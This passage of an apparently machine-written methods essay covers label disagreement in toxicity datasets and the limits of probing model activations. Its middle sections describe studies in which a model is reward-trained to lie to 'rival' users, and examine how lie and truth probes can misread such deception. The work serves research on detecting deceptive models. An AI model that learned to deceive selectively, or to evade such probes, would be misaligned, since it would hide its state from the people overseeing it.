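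Six ratings per post are too few to show the full range of opinion on any one post. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and asked 123 raters in the United States to judge every one on 16 safety questions. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets.

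In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have a broader idea of what is unsafe, but part of the gap may come from majority voting. Only 33% of the individual ratings were "unsafe", and a conversation that a third of the raters called unsafe would still count as safe. With 104 votes per conversation, a researcher can lower the threshold for "unsafe" and see how much of the gap disappears.

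Aroyo and colleagues also compared how much raters within each ethnic group agreed with one another. Latine raters agreed most on a chance-corrected measure, but White raters agreed most on two simpler measures. Whether one group seems more consistent than another can therefore depend on the statistic used.

### Learning the annotator instead of the task

Another problem arises when a few people produce most of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT on three datasets for which crowdworkers had written sentences or questions, with and without a code that identified the writer. The code raised accuracy on all three, for example from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from their text alone, so it could use their writing habits even without the code.

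Geva and colleagues next tested BERT on questions from workers who had contributed nothing to the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, it was higher in some cases and lower in others. To check whether the new workers had simply written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's test examples into training. Accuracy then rose quickly on two of the datasets, by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the writers' habits, rather than the difficulty of their questions, explained the earlier drops.

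The result applies directly to a probe trained on texts that workers wrote, such as short moral scenarios. It applies less well to toxicity data, where workers rate other people's comments, so their own writing style doesn't appear in the text. A weaker version of the effect could still occur if one strict rater handled most of the comments from a single forum, because the probe could then learn that forum's vocabulary as a sign of toxicity. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and testing. For rated comments, this means computing the test labels only from people whose ratings were not used in the training labels.

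### How much of the disagreement is noise

Much of what looks like a difference in values could be carelessness. Xu and Jurgens report that Abercrombie and colleagues found annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose each answer independently departs from a person's settled view with probability e. Two answers from the same person then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a rate of 25% implies an e of about 15%. Two people with identical views would also differ 25% of the time. In Röttger and colleagues' descriptive group, pairs of annotators differed 26% of the time. If those annotators contradicted themselves as often as Abercrombie's did, noise could explain nearly all of their disagreement.

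The same experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Random assignment should have put about as many careless people in the prescriptive group, but pairs in that group differed only 6% of the time. Wrong clicks therefore explain little of the 26%, unless the guidelines also made people more attentive. People may still have wavered, because someone without guidelines may have no settled view of a borderline comment and answer differently on another day. To separate wavering from lasting differences, a researcher has to show the same people some of the same comments again, preferably after they have forgotten their first answers.

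There is also evidence against large, consistent differences between demographic groups. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared labels from three language models with those of individual annotators in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed slightly more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. How much the annotators disagreed among themselves was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator.

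Part of that last result is arithmetic, since a single label can match at most six of ten raters on a 6–4 split. Brown and colleagues also measured agreement with models, not between groups of people. Still, their findings are a reason not to assume that race, gender or education explains a split. They are compatible with Sap and colleagues' results, in which beliefs mattered more than race.

Another test is whether disagreement can be predicted from the text. Random slips should be equally likely on every comment, so the text wouldn't help predict them. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the share of annotators who chose each label. On a hate speech dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55, so at least part of that disagreement depends on the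 text. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, the correlation was only 0.02, although the best large model reached 0.23 when prompted. The share of noise evidently varies a great deal between datasets.

Relabelling shows how stable the final labels are. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of ordinary handwritten digits and about 33% of artificial images that blend two digits, whose original labels came from a model. Agreement among the new annotators was high for both sets (alpha of 0.97 and 0.84), so labelers can agree with each other and still disagree with another source of labels.

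Toxicity labels can be much less stable, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 40% of the rater pool would call a certain comment toxic. With four raters and a threshold of two votes, as is typical in Civil Comments, the comment has a 52% chance of being labeled toxic. Two groups of raters from the same pool would therefore label it differently about half the time. If a probe "misses" such a comment, the mismatch may only reflect which raters happened to be chosen.

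The following table brings these checks together.

| Cause of disagreement | Sign in the records | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless errors | A rater changes answers on clear comments, works unusually fast or gives everything the same label. | Remove the rater's votes or collect more votes per comment. |
| Ambiguous comments | Votes split within every group, and raters change their own answers on these comments. | Use the share of votes as the label and report results for these comments separately. |
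| Unclear instructions | Raters explain the rule in different ways, and agreement rises once the guidelines settle the point. | Rewrite the guidelines and relabel. |
| Lasting differences between people | Raters repeat their own answers, and the same people take the same side on comment after comment. | Keep a separate set of labels for each side. |

Quality filters can remove raters who sincerely disagree as well as those who are careless. Aroyo and colleagues filtered on speed and identical answers, which have little to do with a rater's opinions. A filter that instead dropped everyone who often disagrees with the majority would remove all of group B from the example and raise alpha to 1. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere belief from noise needs more work, even with their unusually rich data.

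### Whether the labels still come from people

Crowdworkers earn more if they work faster, so they have a reason to let a language model do the task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to write summaries, recorded their keystrokes and ran a classifier that detects machine-written text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

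That estimate is more than three years old and concerns writing, where a model saves a lot of effort. Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear how far it extends to tasks less suited to language models. Rating a comment takes one click, so a model saves less effort, but a worker with hundreds of comments to rate could still automate the job. When Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowdworkers for their 2026 study, they disabled copying and pasting and added checks for bots. These precautions make cheating harder but don't measure how common it is.

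If many workers copied their answers from a language model, H could stop being a human category, and a high probe score might show only that the probed model and the workers' model classify comments alike. Agreement statistics wouldn't reveal this, because workers who consult the same model will tend to give the same answers, which would raise alpha.

A researcher can look for workers whose answers match a popular model's even on comments that other workers disagree about. A match doesn't prove that a worker used the model, since some workers may honestly give the same answers, but it is a reason to examine their timing and repeated answers. A small set of labels collected under supervision gives a firmer comparison.

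### How well models reproduce the spread of human judgments

A model that estimates people's judgment could estimate the majority's answer, the share of people on each side, or both. Ni and colleagues tested these abilities separately on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They asked each model what percentage of people would choose a label. As a second estimate, they asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers.

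Models' stated percentages came closer than their repeated answers to the real split among people in 92.5% of the comparisons on randomly chosen items. Repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority's label, so skill at predicting that label is poor evidence of skill at estimating the split, and vice versa. Amin and colleagues, who obtained fairly accurate estimates from models, had also asked for percentages.

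Some kinds of training may make the spread harder to capture. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models trained on problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. A sample of the reasoning models' explanations tended to be written as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. These models date from around the start of 2025, so current ones may do better.

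Newer models have shown a similar weakness when researchers relied on repeated answers. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers for each of 2,000 Reddit comments from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared them with people's choices among 28 emotion categories. The correlation between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of people's was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model trained on the dataset's human labels. But repeated answers reflect the model's own uncertainty, and a model could give the same answer every time and still be able to predict that people would disagree.

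Disagreement between different models is a better guide to which texts divide people. Nakamura and colleagues gave the texts from the 14 studies to 13 models and measured how evenly the models split, on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 0.5 (half and half). In the studies where the human coders agreed more, the split averaged 0.075 for texts the coders labeled unanimously and 0.250 for the rest. The models also matched a human coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when they didn't.

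How to interpret a mismatch between a model's label and the crowd's therefore depends on how much the raters agreed. If they split 6–4, another group of people might well have chosen the model's label. If all ten raters called a comment toxic and the model consistently labels it harmless, it is much more plausible that the model's concept of toxicity differs from theirs. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they keep the vote counts alongside the final labels.

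## Why a high score cannot settle whose concept it is

Careful labelling makes H better defined, but a high score against H still doesn't show which concept the probe reads. The candidate concepts agree on clear cases, and the contested comments that could distinguish them are usually a small part of the test set.

### What 95% accuracy leaves open

Let H stand for the crowd's label on a comment and M for the label that the model's own evaluation would give it, each 1 for toxic or 0 for harmless. Suppose for now that we can observe both. Three numbers then determine the probe's accuracy:

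- a is the share of comments on which H and M agree.
- r is the probability that the probe gives the shared label when they agree.
- q is the probability that the probe matches H when they differ.

With only two possible labels, a probe that doesn't match H on a disagreement must match M. Therefore

accuracy against H = ar + (1 − a)q

accuracy against M = ar + (1 − a)(1 − q)

and the difference between the two is (1 − a)(2q − 1).

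Suppose a is 0.92 and r is 0.97. A probe that matches the crowd on every disagreement is about 97% accurate against H. A probe that matches the model's evaluation on every disagreement is still about 89% accurate. Most researchers would consider 89% decent for a toxicity probe, even though this probe never matches the crowd where the crowd and the model differ.

In practice the researcher doesn't know r either, so more explanations fit the same score. If r is about 0.946, an accuracy of 95% against H means q is 1. If r is 1, the same accuracy means q is only 0.375, so the probe matches the model on five-eighths of the disagreements. An accuracy well above a would be more informative. At 99%, q would have to be at least 0.875. But few probes for contested concepts score that high, and a researcher who can't observe M doesn't know a.

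The quantity to measure is therefore q, using only the disagreement set. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference between probes an overall score can miss. It tested whether a model's activations contain information about whether that model will answer a question correctly, beyond what other models' activations contain. For each of three models, it compared a probe trained on the model's own activations with probes trained on other models' activations for the same questions. On the full test sets, the probes usually worked about equally well. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, the probe trained on the model's own activations predicted better in all nine comparisons. On mathematical questions that only one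 got right, it had no advantage.

Ashuach and colleagues trained on all the questions and tested only on disagreements. In a disagreement set the two labels are opposites, so a probe trained there could predict one label by reading the other and reversing it. Klein warns of a similar problem in testing, where a probe that reads the reverse of M would match H on every disagreement and look like a perfect probe for H. Reporting r alongside q reveals this problem, because a reversed probe gets nearly all the comments where H and M agree wrong.

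A high q counts against the claim that the probe reads M, but it doesn't show whether the probe reads J or wording that correlates with the crowd's labels, because either kind of probe would have a high q.

### How many disagreements the test needs

If q is 0.5, the probe matches the crowd no more often than it matches the model. To tell a q of 0.7 from 0.5, a researcher can use a formula from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of guidance from the US standards agency:

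N ≥ [(1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ 0.2]²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the 0.2 is the difference itself. The result is 46.6, so the test needs 47 disagreements. If disagreements occur on 8% of comments, the test needs about 590 comments. An optional correction from NIST adds five disagreements and raises the total to 650 comments.

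These totals are averages, so about half of all random samples of 590 comments would contain fewer than 47 disagreements. A sample of about 740 has a 95% chance of containing at least 47. Detecting a smaller difference, such as a q of 0.6 rather than 0.5, takes 194 disagreements, or about 2,400 comments.

The disagreements should also include both comments that only the crowd labels toxic and comments that only the model's evaluation labels toxic. If the crowd labels all 47 comments toxic and the model's evaluation labels none of them toxic, a probe that gives high scores to anything harsh will match the crowd on all 47, whichever concept it detects. With both kinds of comment, the researcher can check whether the probe ranks the crowd's toxic comments above the model's.

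### When two labels are identical in training

To see the difference between H and M, a researcher needs test comments on which they disagree. But if H and M agree on every training comment, the labels can't favor either one. Christiano and colleagues made this point about the direct translator and the human simulator, which fit error-free training data equally well.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this situation perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The instructions to a language model state that an "access flag" is set to 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

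Every trial has two labels of interest, the true value and the answer that the rules prescribe. They are identical on ally trials and opposite on rival trials. Suppose one researcher trains a probe for the truth on ally trials alone, and another trains a probe for the prescribed answer on the same trials. Both give logistic regression the same activations and labels, so it minimises the same loss and produces the same probe, with the same w and b.

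On rival trials, it matters whether a probe's AUROC is computed against the truth or the prescribed answer, because the two labels are always opposite. Reversing every label turns each correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one and vice versa, while ties still count as half, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1. Jayabahu confirmed this for 751 combinations of experiment and layer, as a check on the code, since the result follows from the labels alone. The same holds for H and M on any disagreement set, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 against the crowd's labels has an AUROC of 0.3 against the model's.

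### What happened on rival trials

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Afterwards, the model answered allies truthfully at least 99.8% of the time and lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, across three separate training runs. Someone who thought the probe detected truth might conclude that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

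A second probe, trained on both ally and rival trials with the true value as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same rival trials, so the activations still contained information about the true value. The first probe's scores contained it too, since reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.994. Yetman argues that if every probe a researcher tries fails, this is strong evidence that the activations lack the information. Here, drawing that conclusion from the first probe's failure alone would have been a serious mistake.

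In four reward-trained models, the directions of the two probes were 54 to 58 degrees apart at the final layer. They would be 180 degrees apart if the second probe were just the first with its sign reversed.

When two concepts match perfectly in the training data, that match doesn't determine which one a probe will follow. One Llama model and one Mistral model learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the true value was. Their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials, while Gemma's was near zero. Even in the models where the final-layer probe ranked the truth backwards, ally-trained probes at some earlier layers ranked it perfectly. Testing accuracy on more ally trials would not have revealed these differences.

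Jayabahu's second probe trained on 700 trials and the first on only about 350, so extra data may explain part of the improvement. Klein's experiments avoid this problem because each probe trained on 2,000 texts, however closely the two attributes were linked. When the training data linked gender and occupation, changing a person's gender moved the surgeon-or-nurse score by up to 42% of the gap between occupations. The net effect was at most 8% among the most accurate probes when the two were unrelated in training. Klein also linked first-person words such as "I" to negative product reviews. The two are unrelated in ordinary reviews, but the correlation in the training data was enough to make the probes depend on those words as well.

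### Measuring partial aliasing

Aliasing is usually partial, and a researcher can often measure it before training a probe. For example, some researchers train lie detectors by instructing a model to be honest or deceptive and using the instruction as the label. The model doesn't always obey, so this label can differ from whether it actually lied. With equal numbers of trials under each instruction, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at the rate

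½ [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of the relevant trials when told to be honest and on 68.8% when told to deceive, so the two labels agreed on 78.5% of them. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so the labels agreed on 100%, and more trials like these could not have shown which of the two a probe had learned.

Jayabahu suggests a minimum of 25 disagreements before attempting a comparison, which takes 500 trials at 95% agreement and 2,500 at 99%. That minimum is lower than the 47 disagreements needed to detect a q of 0.7. Researchers should also measure the agreement rate on the kind of items they will use in the test. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, an average over several instruction wordings underestimated the number of disobedient trials under new wordings by 47%.

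### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare probe scores between models, or between prompts given to one model. They can train a new probe for each condition or use one frozen probe throughout. If they train new probes and the score changes, the cause may be a change in the activations or in the probe.

Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 instructions for how to treat rivals. A frozen probe, trained on ally trials under one instruction, predicted the truth on rival trials under the other 14 with AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. The AUROCs of refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. The model and activations were the same, so the difference came from the probes.

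Similar behaviour didn't guarantee similar probe scores either. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A researcher who compares a model before and after safety training could make the same mistake. If a refitted toxicity probe ranks contested comments differently, the model's evaluation may have changed, or the new probe may capture a different mixture of H and M. Scoring one frozen probe on both versions of the model helps separate these explanations, but a frozen probe can fail too. When Jayabahu moved probes from the original game to one in which the model had to work out the value, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 for the reward-trained Gemma model, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

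### How far the game carries over

The proof applies to any two labels that coincide in training, but the experiments cover only one game with one-letter answers. In the main version, the instructions also state the value outright, so the second probe may simply read a copy of the prompt.

Making the model infer the value addresses this concern. For example, the instructions give the lengths of two queues and a rule for turning the comparison into a 0 or a 1. In a Gemma model that followed written instructions to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of trial performed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. But this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials, and reward training never produced a model that reliably told allies the truth and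 deceived rivals about an inferred value.

A perfect AUROC also does not show that the model uses the direction. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations of an instructed Gemma model at layer 32 and counted truthful answers to rivals when the true value was 1. Across a range of strengths, the share of truthful answers varied from 37% to 52% with the direction from the mixed training data, and from 16% to 93% with the ally-trained direction. The mixed-data probe was better at detecting the truth but had a weaker effect on behaviour, which supports Sharkey and colleagues' advice to treat probes only as a source of hypotheses about what a model uses.

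### A probe for correctness that follows the model's judgment

In Jayabahu's game, the experimenter sets the rule that determines the prescribed answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) comes closer to the contrast between H and M because it compares whether an answer is correct with whether the model believes it is.

Lu had four models, with up to 14 billion parameters, answer questions about mathematics and films. For each question that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before asking the model for its judgment. Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for incorrect answers from those for correct ones, without using the model's judgments.

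Lu applied directions learned from mathematics to films, and the reverse, for a total of eight tests across the four models. Each test used answers on which correctness and the model's judgment conflicted. In all eight, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874 for this order. So although the labels marked correctness, the directions tended to follow the model's judgment.

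A simplified version of Lu's mathematics suggests why. Suppose the activations contain a part u that tracks correctness and a part v that tracks the model's judgment, so that

x = ou + sv

where o is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and s is +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. If a researcher uses only answers on which the two labels agree, the averages are u + v and −u − v, and the direction between them is 2(u + v). On the disagreements, wrong but endorsed answers have activations −u + v, and right but rejected answers have u − v. The first group's average score exceeds the second's by

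4(|v|² − |u|²)

The direction therefore follows whichever part is larger in the activations, even if the researcher named it after the other. The same calculation applies to toxicity if u tracks the crowd's label and v tracks the model's evaluation. Logistic regression also depends on how widely the activations vary, so the size of the two parts alone doesn't determine the direction of every probe.

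Lu's results cover only answers that the model judged with confidence, and the directions were simple differences of averages. The model's yes or no may also reflect how familiar or fluent an answer seemed. Still, the results are direct evidence that a probe named after one label source can follow a different one.

### When nobody can observe M

Jayabahu knew the true value on every trial and Lu had an answer key, so one side of each comparison was certain, but neither side is certain for toxicity. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares people's and models' ethical judgments, treats the human majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". It also compares the reasons people and models select, because two judges can give the same label for different reasons.

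M is even harder to measure because it is an internal variable that no one can observe directly. The researcher has to approximate it with another label source, M′, such as the model's decisions about which comments to polish for publication. M′ will contain errors, since the model may decline to polish a comment because it is spam, or agree because the user insisted.

Even a few errors can distort q. Suppose again that H and M agree on 92% of comments, and that M′ differs from M on a random 5%. M′ correctly records a real disagreement on 0.08 × 0.95, or 7.6%, of all comments. On another 0.92 × 0.05, or 4.6%, H and M agree, but an error in M′ makes them appear to disagree. More than a third of the apparent disagreements are therefore false, and on those comments a probe with an r of 0.97 will match H almost every time, whichever concept it reads.

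| Error rate of M′ | Apparent disagreements that are real | Apparent q when true q is 0 | Apparent q when true q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 62% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.54 | 0.76 |

With a 10% error rate, a probe that matches M on every real disagreement appears to match the crowd slightly more often than the model. Collecting more comments makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias. Errors in H have the opposite effect. If a comment is labeled toxic only because of which four raters saw it, a probe that reads the crowd's usual standard will appear to match M′.

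Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a new test without a perfect way to tell who is ill. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts generally advise against giving a third test only to the patients on whom two tests disagree, because this gives biased estimates. Asking a second model to settle only the comments on which H and M′ differ would carry the same risk, because the errors they share would go unexamined.

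Using three imperfect sources for every comment isn't enough by itself either. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a full model that has 13 unknowns for three tests: how common the disease is, two error rates for each test and two measures of dependence for each pair of tests. Researchers can solve for them only by adding assumptions, such as that two tests make their errors independently.

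Algebraic corrections exist, but *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* notes that they require known error rates and independent errors. Both requirements are hard to meet for toxicity. No one has measured how often a model's decisions depart from its internal evaluation, and an insulting word could affect both the probe and the decision to polish a comment. A medical researcher can sometimes wait for a more reliable test, but M may not exist as a single variable.

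A toxicity researcher should therefore estimate q against several approximations of M that are likely to fail for different reasons. For example, testing both which of two comments the model chooses and whether it repeats one of them is more useful than asking it two versions of the same yes-or-no question, because the two versions would probably share most of their errors.

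## Getting labels from sources other than crowdworkers

To find out whose concept a probe detects, a researcher needs at least one other set of labels to compare with the crowd's. Labels from each possible source reflect a different meaning of "toxic".

| Label source | A comment counts as toxic when... | What the labels encode |
|---|---|---|
| A separate group of annotators | most of that group call it toxic | that group's category |
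| Experts | it breaks a written policy as they understand it | the policy |
| Another language model | that model calls it toxic under a particular prompt | the other model's category, or its estimate of people's |
| The probed model's ratings | the model gives it a high number when asked | what the model states about the comment |
| Texts written to a specification | the model wrote it after a request for a toxic comment | the model's idea of how toxic comments read |
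| The probed model's neutral answers | the model keeps calling it toxic when nothing pushes it towards another answer | the model's default verdict |
| A redefined label | it meets the researcher's new rule | the new rule |

Researchers also use a model's success rate on a task, or its choices between options, as labels.

### Separate groups of annotators

The cheapest alternative is to use votes the researcher already has. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism labels for posts in several Arabic dialects, describes ways to avoid merging everyone's votes: giving a classifier one output per annotator, training separate classifiers for groups of annotators who tend to vote the same way, or predicting the verdict of a panel the researcher chooses. For a probe, this means finding a separate w and b for each group on the same activations.

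In the earlier example of ten raters and 100 comments, using group B's labels would restore the 30 toxic comments that majority voting erased. A probe trained on group B's labels might predict that group's votes as well as another probe predicts group A's. That would show that the activations carry information about both categories, but not which group the model's own evaluation is closer to, if either.

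When a researcher groups raters by how they voted, the groups will disagree on the comments used to form them even if everyone voted at random, because some raters will vote alike by chance. The researcher should therefore check that the same split appears on other comments. Each group also has fewer raters than the whole pool, so chance has more influence on its labels.

### Experts and written policies

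A news site can ask trained reviewers to apply its policy. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on identifying speakers' attributes from their words, an expert settles disputed labels. Annotators and a language model first label the texts separately, and the annotators see the model's output only after making their own judgments, so that it can't sway them. The expert then reviews each text on which the labels differ and applies refined guidelines.

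The model sometimes detected clues that people had overlooked, such as the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. An expert can correct an oversight like that. For the remark about the council's defenders, however, an expert can only say whether it breaks the policy.

Settling only the disagreements leaves shared errors unexamined, as it does with medical tests. A policy may also depend on facts outside the comment, such as whether the commenter has been warned. A probe can't read such facts from the comment's activations, so its errors in these cases aren't evidence about the model's concept.

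### Another language model

Language models label text cheaply and often well. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites one study in which ChatGPT-3.5 did better than crowdworkers but not better than trained annotators, and another in which ChatGPT-4 did better than both. However, changing the model or the prompt can change the category that the labels encode.

*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) compared human coders' labels with those from 20 combinations of four models and five prompts. The labels recorded whether each of 2,459 replies to YouTube videos was rational. Most combinations were 84% or 85% accurate, but they differed widely in how many replies they labelled rational. Instructions based on a different study's wording raised that number.

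The model annotators also shared errors. If each had independently been wrong 15% of the time, all 20 would have matched the human label on about 4% of replies (0.85²⁰). They all matched it on about 20%, so some replies were evidently easy for every model. On the rest, the models agreed with one another more than with the human coders. When annotators were simulated with independent errors, at least 13 of the 20 matched the human label on nearly every reply, but at least 13 of the real models did so on only about 80%.

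These models date from 2024, but *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a similar problem with labels closer to toxicity. It found that models trained to be helpful and harmless err in a consistent direction, applying harmful labels too often or too rarely. Human disagreement looks more like random scatter.

Adding more models therefore helps less than it seems to. *JABER* (2026) warns that models' errors become more alike when the models share a family, training data or prompts. If every pair of n annotators has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

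n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent annotators. With 20 annotators and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Choosing models with different weaknesses may help more. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* cites a study in which an ensemble wasn't enough by itself, but combining two models with opposite biases improved the labels.

Shared errors are especially misleading when a researcher wants to know whose concept a probe reads. If the annotating model and the probed model were trained similarly, they may also evaluate comments similarly, and a probe that reads M will then match the annotating model's labels. But a probe that reads a wording cue that both models respond to will match them too. Checking the annotating model's labels against the crowd's doesn't rule out such a cue because, as *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out, a model that repeats people's errors will agree with them.

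A researcher who wants an approximation of J can instead ask another model how a particular group would judge each comment. Amin and colleagues divide the systematic error in such estimates into a distorted picture of who belongs to the group and distortion in processing that picture. In people, the two tend to bias the estimate in the same direction, because a person's social circle affects both. In models, the two errors may come from different stages of training and partly cancel out. But the labels still reflect the annotating model's estimate, which may differ from the probed model's.

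### What a model's ratings measure

Asking the probed model for its evaluation seems the most direct way to learn it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what models' ratings of themselves measure for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. After each turn, they asked questions such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

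They also trained a probe for each state on responses that the model wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. Adding a probe's direction to the model's activations changed its responses as expected, as judged by another model, which suggests that the probes captured something relevant.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Where the probe's score before the question was positively and significantly related to the rating, it explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average. The score after the question, just before the model answered, explained 13.6%. The question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message, and a question about the length of the last response moved it just as far.

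The ratings weren't very specific either. A rating was more strongly related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and chance would give about eight. A finer comparison did find that ratings were slightly more strongly related to the right probe. Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings evidently depend on the probed directions, but they don't cleanly measure any one state.

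These ratings were about the model itself rather than a text, so the figures don't carry over directly to ratings of how toxic a comment is, but the method does. A researcher who trains a toxicity probe on the model's ratings should take activations from before the rating question, to avoid studying a state that the question created. It would also help to ask the model to rate related qualities, such as rudeness and sadness, and check that the toxicity probe predicts the toxicity ratings best.

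### Texts that the model writes to a specification

A researcher can avoid asking for a judgment by having the model write the texts. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, used this method to study how models represent the people who write to them. They worked with warmth, which concerns a person's intentions, and competence, which concerns the ability to carry them out. Psychologists use these two dimensions to describe impressions of people.

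In the first attempt, three models with up to 8 billion parameters wrote messages from imaginary users with given traits, then read each message as if the user had just sent it and reported an impression of that user. The reports matched the requested traits only 48% to 57% of the time, close to guessing, because the models nearly always called the user warm and competent. When the question referred to "the author" instead of the user, the reports matched 60% to 81% of the time. Politeness towards the user seems to have affected the first set of answers.

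Deas and McKeown therefore used the requested traits as labels. They combined 131 words for warmth or coldness with 104 for competence or incompetence, in both orders, and added each word on its own. With ten messages for each request, every model wrote

10 × (2 × 131 × 104 + 131 + 104) = 274,830

messages. The researchers passed these back through the model that wrote them and trained probes to recover the traits from its activations. The best probes were about 80% to 90% accurate for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence.

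Four language researchers also compared pairs of messages and chose the one that showed more warmth or competence. Their choices matched the requested traits well, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.68. This shows that the models write these traits in ways people recognise, but it doesn't test the probes. The raters were also told to judge how other people would see the messages, so their choices were estimates of other people's judgment.

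#### An impression of the user, or a way of writing?

The probes might detect the model's impression of a message's author, or they might detect the style the model adopts when asked for a particular trait. For example, one message from a "caring, unintelligent" user began "hey i dont no alot bout computors". A probe could label this message correctly by detecting misspellings, even if the model forms no impression of the author.

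Deas and McKeown found that the probes did better at most layers than classifiers that saw only which words each message contained. This is evidence that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. But word counts miss much of a writer's style, and Deas and McKeown suggest that this is why the word-based classifiers did worse on competence than on warmth.

They also applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. Higher warmth and competence scores went with better responses, as rated by a larger model, and lower competence scores went with more hedging. According to their regression, responses to messages scored as certainly competent contain about 30% to 50% as many hedging words as responses to messages scored as certainly incompetent. The scores therefore predict behaviour, but the analysis adjusted only for the length of the message and the response. A vague or garbled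 message could produce a hedged, poor response however the model represents its author.

A test with dialects comes closer to separating the explanations. The probes scored texts in African American Language significantly lower on competence, and somewhat lower on warmth, than texts with matching content in White Mainstream English. The model could be applying a stereotype to the writer. The lower scores could also come from the training texts, because the messages written for incompetent users contained many informal spellings, some of which also occur in African American Language. A probe that detected only those spellings would give the same result.

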